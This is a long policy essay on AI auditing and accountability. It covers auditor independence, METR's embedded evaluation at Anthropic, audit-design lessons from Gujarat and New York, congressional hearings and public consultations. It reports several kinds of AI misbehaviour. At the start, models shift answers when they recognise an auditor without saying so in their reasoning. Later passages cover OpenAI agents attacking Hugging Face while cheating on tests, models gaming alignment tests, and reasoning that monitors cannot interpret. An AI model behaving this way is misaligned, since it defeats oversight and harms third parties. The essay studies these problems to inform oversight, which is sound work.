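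In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. In the comparable runs with Askell's identity, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned it in 30%, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning to check whether it recognised them will therefore usually find no sign of it, even if their name has changed the answer.

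Shifts this small would not change the conclusion of a well-run audit, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. They did not test whether a model hides dangerous abilities from a known auditor, which would be far more serious, but they worry that behaviour like this could be a precursor to such hiding.

As a precaution, auditors can test from accounts with ordinary names, although models can identify some authors by writing style alone. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objects that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an auditor should compare staged tests with logs of ordinary use. That requires at least level 2 access, because a level 1 auditor doesn't get the logs.

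Evaluators who test a model through its owner's API also reveal their questions to the lab, which could train its next model on them. MINT Research describes a trial in August 2026 in which AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process, but the trial was an advance on January, when similar tools had run only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

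### Too few people who can do it

Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. METR alone does not meet that standard, as its own reviewers implied when they excluded biology and cybersecurity from their review. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

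METR's autumn assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and it covered one question at one company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction). If each of the six companies in the accord needed one study of this size for each kind of risk twice a year, the work would occupy roughly 25 people full time. This estimate leaves out continuous monitoring and every other developer. Many qualified people also own shares in a lab. The accord's December deadline is close, so all six companies may soon be competing for the same few teams.

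Public bodies could supply some of the missing staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and checking a lab's claims is expensive. Private auditors under public oversight could handle the tests that need only an API, along with audits of governance and security, which other industries already know how to do.

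Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this, as it does in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The comparison is imperfect, because there are far fewer frontier labs than drug companies. But even a much smaller staff would be hard to recruit on government pay, since the same people can work for a lab.

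The labs see a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes third-party assessment as a complement to a lab's internal work. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who can then tell the public what they conclude.

"Complement" is a fair description of the outside testing. A lab's own staff know the model best and can test it every day, and no outside team of three could replace them. But the word also serves the labs' interests, because a complement to an internal process can't overrule it. METR could write that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed, and Anthropic could still disagree and carry on.

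## Can an auditor hired by the lab be independent?

METR has criticised Anthropic in print more than once, but its staff are inside the company only because Anthropic invited them. A lab usually has power over an auditor it hires, because it selects and pays the auditor, decides what it may see, and can replace it for the next audit.

These powers can distort a report even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a lab and hopes to keep the work for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor $2 million on average, which is a year's income from the lab. The auditor may never do this calculation, but somebody at the firm will probably suggest softening the criticism.

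According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. When NTIA (2024), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI accountability, some respondents feared that companies would capture the AI auditors they hired in the same way.

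An auditor that refuses the lab's money escapes only one of the four powers. METR told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that it takes no funding from frontier labs, but it can't do its work without their permission. Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has heard evaluators say they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", and who asked what they were avoiding saying.

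### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, and the factories used to choose and pay these firms. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested another system with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

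The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. They made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, so no plant could reward a friendly report.
3. A separate technical team went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
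4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended partly on how well its readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

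Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them and kept reporting too favorably on the plants that had hired them. So the false reports came mainly from the incentives, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would probably have achieved less than changing who paid them. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits in 2015.

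### How much of this would work for AI?

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. The companies would pay into a fund, and somebody else would use it to pay the auditors. Even at $5 million an audit, well above Brundage and colleagues' starting price for a moderately deep one, two audits a year at each of the six companies in the White House accord would cost only $60 million a year.

Random assignment is harder because so few teams can do the work. A lottery between two or three qualified groups still prevents a lab from picking the most lenient one. But each speciality would need its own lottery, because a biology team can't do the work of a team that studies cyberattacks, and every team entered would need security checks and confidentiality agreements beforehand.

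Re-checks would work for only some claims. A second engineer can measure the dust from a chimney and find out whether the first one lied. In an AI audit, a second team could repeat a benchmark or look up the date on which staff first used a model, provided the lab had kept that version and its logs. But it couldn't verify a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" in the same way, because two competent, honest teams might read the same evidence and disagree. Paying them for agreement would only encourage them to guess each other's answer.

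Cotra (2026), who studies AI risk, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why so much depends on judgement. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, labs seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could check, and a model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature and wants the evidence itself to be public. If she is right, independence matters more for AI than for dust readings, because an auditor's bias would be much harder to catch.

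Labs also lack a regulator like Gujarat's, which received the audits and could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. The plants presumably cleaned up because a truthful report could now bring those penalties. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the lab's own board. Better incentives for the auditor could make that report more truthful without changing how the lab behaves.

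### New York City's missing audits

New York City requires audits of a much simpler kind of AI. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

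The city's rules on independence are fairly strict. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

Few employers posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. So an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply.

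The New York State Comptroller's office found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city department in charge of enforcement relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. So few complaints are unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The department itself checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

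*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cites New York's law as a mandate so narrow that it apparently did little to change employers' behaviour. The group also warns that badly designed assessments can miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. New York's experience suggests that a rule against financial ties achieves little if the audited company can decide that it needs no audit. Frontier labs would find that harder to do because they are so well known, but they can still decide what counts as an adequate audit.

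### Desks inside the lab

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier company to permanently host a team of outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He committed Anthropic to it immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to make those rivals do the same.

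By October, six METR employees had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Critics saw working inside the lab as a threat to auditors' independence. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to have access to people, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge, join the staff for drinks on Friday nights and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

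Chiodo's two demands conflict because an auditor can learn some things only by questioning the engineers, and will get to know them in the process.

Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggested. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its own supervision. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed said that capture set in within weeks. Unlike METR's staff, those supervisors had the protection of a public salary and legal backing.

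The second dispute was over what evaluators may publish. Amodei promised them the right to publish their findings, but Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

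METR's heavily redacted assessment in November was the first test of Amodei's rule. The rule held in one respect, since METR could still publish its unwelcome view about the warning threshold. But METR says some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Edwards was partly right. Anthropic's stated reason, that the details could speed up other developers, is a safety reason if one fears a race, but any company would say the same about its trade secrets. No outsider can tell whether safety or commercial secrecy was the main reason for a particular cut. A neutral referee who could read the whole text and rule on disputed cuts would help, though one more person would then see the secrets.

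In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to the idea of letting the industry police itself. He accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf would not entrust him with so much power.

### Friends, funders and shared beliefs

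The choice of METR caused a separate argument. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from the audit.

Gyges also disputes METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, paid for the organisation from which METR grew. More recently, METR received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected this money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

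Two of these objections are practical and don't depend on personal friendships. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

Curi reports that White House officials and some AI executives consider several evaluators too close to the labs, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. One of METR's lead investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that former lab employees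 are well suited to testing models.

The two complaints predict opposite errors. Friendship with lab staff should make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI may kill everyone should make it too quick to find danger. These errors don't cancel out. Even an honest evaluator that shares a lab's view of the future may join the lab in concentrating on AI that escapes human control and neglecting other risks, such as the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers.

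METR's critical reviews in May and November are evidence that it can criticise Anthropic. But both times METR agreed that the overall risk was low, so nobody knows yet what would happen if it told Anthropic to stop.

A commercial evaluator would have different ties, and perhaps stronger ones. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, more than 13 times CAISI's current budget. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but its interests are mixed, as those of Enron's auditor were. It earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have little reason to alarm them.

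### What the remedies would cost

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), two researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, propose a federal body that would assign auditors to labs instead of letting labs choose their own. It would also accredit the auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

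This is close to the Gujarat design. The lab would no longer control its auditor's selection, payment or replacement, but it would still control the auditor's access unless a law required the lab to grant it. The opt-in is a serious weakness because the riskiest labs could stay out, as they can with voluntary government tests. A possible model is the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its budget is roughly $400 million a year, but a body for a handful of labs would need far less.

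Political pressure may threaten an auditor's independence more than being paid by the lab does. The federation proposes private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But a federal clearinghouse that accredits those auditors would be exposed too. An administration that disliked METR could withhold its accreditation, and the current administration removed the head of CAISI after four days.

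In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Accreditation of this kind keeps out unqualified evaluators, but a registered evaluator can still depend entirely on the lab that hires it. Applying also takes time and money, which large consultancies can spare more easily than small research groups, and accreditation may lock in today's test methods even as models change.

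Rotating auditors would limit friendships with lab staff and the hope of a renewed contract. American law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. For AI, the main drawback is lost knowledge, because a new team would spend its first weeks learning how the lab works. With so few qualified groups, it makes more sense to rotate individuals every year or two than to replace the whole organisation.

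Disclosure is the easiest remedy. An auditor could publish its fees and any free model use, grants or close relationships with lab staff. Readers could then discount the report, though perhaps not enough. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave even more inflated advice, and the guessers did not correct for it enough.

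The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that assessors need the freedom to decide what they examine and how they describe their findings. It would be hard to get labs to agree to this, because it would expose their secrets and subject them to unwelcome questions. They might respond by inviting auditors less often.

| Remedy | Power it takes from the lab | Main cost | What it leaves |
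|---|---|---|---|
| Central pool and neutral assignment | Selection, payment, replacement | Fees, a new public body, political interference | Control of access |
| Accreditation | The option of hiring an unqualified auditor | Small groups struggle to qualify; methods may go stale | Choice among accredited auditors |
| Rotation | Some of the influence that comes from long relationships | Knowledge of the company | Selection, payment, access |
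| Disclosure of payments and ties | None | Very little | All four |
| Freedom of scope and wording | Some control of access and of the report | Trade secrets; perhaps fewer invitations | Selection, payment, replacement |

Anthropic accepts much of the case for neutral assignment. It proposed, in a policy framework for legislation, that developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that the framework includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law. The law would also prevent a lab from removing them.

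The six accord companies could pool their audit fees this winter without waiting for Congress. They could ask a body they don't control to assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a sample of the checks. Instead, each company is hiring its own auditors, as Gujarat's factories used to do, before the 31 December deadline.

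## What do public hearings and consultations change?

An auditor's report goes mainly to the lab that hired the auditor. Everyone else who wants a say on AI, or an answer from the people who build it, has to rely largely on public hearings and written consultations. Neither can give a lab an order. Whether they are worth holding depends on what one expects of them, because a hearing can do at least four different things:

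- It can gather facts. Witnesses explain what happened to people who would otherwise depend on press reports, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.
- It can make powerful people answer in public. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents soon showed that a lawyer at one of the companies had written the opposite in 1963.
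- It can give affected people a voice. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a huge data centre after residents had packed public meetings to oppose it.
- It can put a matter on the agenda, so that politicians who had ignored it need to have a position.

A hearing can do one of these well and still change very little. After the tobacco executives testified, Congress took another fifteen years to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Tucson residents got a quick result because the council that listened to them also had the power to refuse, which a congressional committee doesn't have over an AI model.

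### Who got to speak in the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI", on subjects ranging from general principles to election deepfakes. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She grouped their statements by theme to find out which ideas about AI the witnesses and senators shared.

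Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. At one point she counts ten of sixteen, but her own list has 21 witnesses, so counting from the list is safer.

| How Leach classifies the witness | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Academia or research, with a tie to the industry | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 |
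| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Eight of the 21 witnesses (38%) came from technology companies, and 13 (62%) had a past or present tie to the industry. But those 13 include some of the industry's best-known critics. Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Margaret Mitchell had led an AI ethics team at Google until the company fired her. The industry's share of the seats is therefore at best a rough guide to its influence.

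Leach's list of those who appeared includes no trade union, no consumer group and nobody who had lost a job or been refused a loan because of an algorithm. Publishers and broadcasters, which already had lobbyists in Washington, spoke at the hearing on journalism.

Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses kept coming back to and senators repeated. All three make regulation look less useful or less possible.

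The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped future tools would help cure cancer, but that current ones could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Leach worries that if the benefits are this large, almost any present harm will seem acceptable.

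The second idea is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal didn't expect a pause in AI development even though experts had asked for one.

Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building AI for American values and that heavy regulation is foreign. One chief executive warned against China's state-driven approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. That approach would exclude a limit on training frontier models from the start, since such a limit doesn't target a particular use.

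Leach's quotations show that senators and executives talked alike, but it is less clear that the senators got their ideas from the executives. Senator Cory Booker, for example, used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Leach also goes too far in writing that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power. At the first hearing, Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a legislative framework that September.

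Congress never enacted the framework. In May 2025, Altman told a different Senate committee that it would be disastrous if companies needed government approval before releasing a model. Because he spoke at public hearings, anyone can compare the two statements and ask him why he changed his mind. This is a modest form of accountability that private meetings don't provide.

Leach treats most of the promised benefits as hype, a judgement that AI's progress since 2023 has weakened. Her question about who benefits and who is harmed doesn't depend on that judgement, but the people best placed to answer it were mostly absent.

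### The rogue AI hearing and what followed

Hawley chaired another hearing, "Rogue AI", on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had already been investigating the attack for some weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reported that Hawley had given OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and that he thought the company was reckless to continue testing after the agents' behaviour came to light.

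Hawley also invited Altman, who declined. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

Altman could decline Hawley's invitation to the hearing because it was not a subpoena. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI evidently had time for politicians in private. The day before the hearing, its president had been in Washington to sign the White House accord, and President Trump and the Speaker of the House had met AI executives behind closed doors. OpenAI's dozens of private meetings may have been useful to both sides, but citizens cannot check what the company said in them.

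Five witnesses testified: the heads of two groups that test AI models, a law professor, an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm, and a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's development. No witness represented a lab or Hugging Face.

The hearing still put useful facts on the record. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had already investigated the attack, and he testified that about 700 of some 10,000 agents took part and that it was an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

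Short, direct questions drew some of the best answers. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, replied, "Minus 12 months." He explained that researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before and had no reliable way to monitor it.

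Kurt Gaudette, a cybersecurity executive, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. His testimony was about the closest the hearing came to including the views of those affected.

But the senators could learn only what these five people knew. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents, so nobody could say how common they were. The senators needed somebody from OpenAI to explain who there had decided to continue testing, and why. The day before, Toh (2026) had urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. Such an examination would require company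 records and staff as well as outside experts.

The nationalism that Leach found in 2023 was still there in 2026. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did, and the Democrat Gary Peters also feared falling behind. This time, however, Gallego challenged the assumption, doubting that a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue agents operate freely. His point suggests that Beijing has its own reasons to want control over AI agents, though it doesn't prove that China would slow down.

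Most of the discussion of new law concerned liability, or who pays for the damage. Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, the law professor, said that people could already sue AI companies, but that the courts would take a long time to settle how existing law applied to AI agents. Hacking laws are difficult to apply to them because they often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human chose the target.

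Ohm recommended strict liability where an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, which would let a victim win compensation without proving that the developer was careless. The bill Hawley had announced the day before was narrower. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, so a victim would still have to prove recklessness, and a lab keeps most of the evidence for that on its own computers.

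By 1 October, the day after the hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal had become law by early December.

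The hearing probably caused very little of this. Hawley announced his bill before the witnesses spoke and introduced it almost immediately afterwards, which left hardly any time to take their advice. Trahan's proposal may have been in preparation for months. The hearing did give Hawley a public occasion to present his bill when attention was scarce. On the eve of the hearing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider negotiations between the parties were stuck. Liability may be easier to agree on than safety standards because it needs no new agency or technical rules.

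The hearing's main achievement was therefore probably to set the agenda, which can matter later even if these bills fail. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were still working on the subject in December.

The hearing did less to make a powerful company answer than two legal actions from the day before. California's attorney general served his subpoena on OpenAI, and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, and it may be right, but it has to make that case to a judge. It could decline the Senate's invitation without legal consequence.

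### Three governments ask for comments

Written consultations look more open than hearings because anyone can comment without an invitation. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations in *Lost in Translation*.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Models whose weights anyone can download |
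| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 74% |
| What came back | A response that linked comments to measures | A final roadmap much like the draft | A report with no details of the comments |

The numbers of submissions are tiny, with the American total at about one for every million residents. None of the governments did much to advertise, and the US government relied mostly on an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. The notice came with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents skipped most of them.

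Colombia's consultation was the least convincing. The ministry released its draft two days before comments opened, did not attach it to the call for comments, and gave people just over a week to respond. It published the final roadmap six days after the deadline, which was enough time to read the 73 comments. When Aaronson and Moreno asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed them carefully and incorporated relevant contributions. But the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes that came from the public.

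Australia made more effort to consult the public. Besides taking written submissions, it held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables, with 549 participants in all. People may have been more willing to comment because a royal commission reported that summer on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. In January 2024 the government summarized the feedback and set out its plans. It responded to points from individual submissions, including an anonymous one, and set up a temporary expert group to help design safety rules.

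Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless give all three governments the same rating. Each informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but none was "responsive". This seems harsh on Australia, whose citizens could at least find out what their government thought of their arguments. However, the government's careful reply to the public did not commit it to anything, and later events fit the rating better. Australia proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI in September 2024, but its national plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

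In the American consultation on open models, most commenters supported such models, though they also saw risks. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found that the agency in charge, the NTIA, neither engaged with the comments nor described them in its final report. In July 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor the dangers of open models but not restrict them for the time being. This was largely what the commenters wanted, but they can't tell whether their comments influenced the recommendation.

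The public probably did not want what the commenters wanted. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. The poll came from a group that favours tighter control of AI, and the word "powerful" may have pushed some people towards opposition, but the gap is large. People who comment on a technical policy tend to have a stake in it, so an agency that followed its comments could move further from what most people think, and collecting more comments from the same sort of people would not help.

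Public comments are more useful for finding arguments than for measuring public opinion. One anonymous submission that points out a real flaw should count for more than a thousand that repeat a slogan. The number of submissions is therefore a poor measure of whether a consultation worked, and governments should explain which arguments they found persuasive and which they did not.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

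The Trump administration received about 10,000 comments while preparing its 2025 AI Action Plan, far more than any of the three consultations above received. About 755 came from organisations and most of the rest from individuals. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the organisations' comments with the plan the White House published on 23 July.

The plan adopted many of the requests organisations had made, including money for AI education and retraining, more electricity for data centres, and closer cooperation between government and industry. It went further than they had asked on data centres, with faster permits and looser environmental rules.

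Individuals got much less of what they asked for. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 who wrote in were worried that companies were training AI on copyrighted work, and many organisations shared the concern, but the plan did not mention copyright. It also left out a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, both of which organisations had often requested. The plan made the campaign against "woke AI" a top priority, although only a few organisations had brought it up.

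The comparison can't establish that the White House listened to organisations and ignored everyone else. The administration already wanted data centres and the power to run them, so it might have written the same passages without receiving any comments. It also seems to have known about the copyright complaints. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump said that enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. That was a response to the 9,000, even if most of them would dislike it, but the plan itself did not include one.

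The plan was nonbinding advice to federal agencies, so nobody had to put the answer in writing. But since 1946, American agencies have generally had to publish a proposed binding rule and consider comments before it takes effect, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

Even this protection works better for some people than for others. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains that agencies facing thousands or millions of comments, many of them form letters, give priority to sophisticated parties whose objections threaten a lawsuit. The article suggests that AI could help ordinary people understand a proposed rule, find the parts that affect them and write comments an agency has to address. This might narrow the gap, though agencies would have many more plausible comments to read.

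A public comment has the most force when people have the right to sue over the agency's reply. American AI policy has lately consisted mostly of plans, executive orders and a voluntary accord, none of which gives the public that right. This hurts industry much less than the public, because industry has other ways to be heard.

### When labs ask the public

Some labs have experimented with consulting the public directly. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) links these experiments to the labs' need for legitimacy after years of criticism. The experiments differ in who took part and in what the labs did with the answers.

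Anthropic ran the best-known consultation, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Claude's "constitution" was then a list of principles used to train the model. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, and asked them what rules an AI should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on those of others, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

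Researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements from the public, kept the ones with broad support and rewrote them as a constitution. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two were about equally capable in language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine kinds of social bias tested.

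Anthropic was free to ignore the results of the exercise, and it mostly did so for its commercial models. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

Participants in the exercise only voted on short statements and couldn't reply to one another. Cohen and Suzor class this as deliberation, in which people are supposed to give one another reasons and perhaps change their minds, but it is closer to an opinion poll in which the respondents write some of the questions.

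In 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed with it, OpenAI accepted some changes and rejected others, such as more freedom to produce political content tailored to particular audiences.

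The rejection was probably wise, since such content would be very useful for propaganda. But it also shows that OpenAI controlled the process, choosing the participants, the questions and which changes to make. To its credit, OpenAI said publicly which changes it had rejected, so its participants learned more about what happened to their suggestions than most of the people who wrote to the White House.

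A citizens' assembly gives people more time to hear from experts and discuss a subject before they make recommendations. The organisers choose members by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population. Belgium held an assembly on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union, where member governments meet. Sixty Belgians met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and agreed on nine messages for European leaders about the future of AI.

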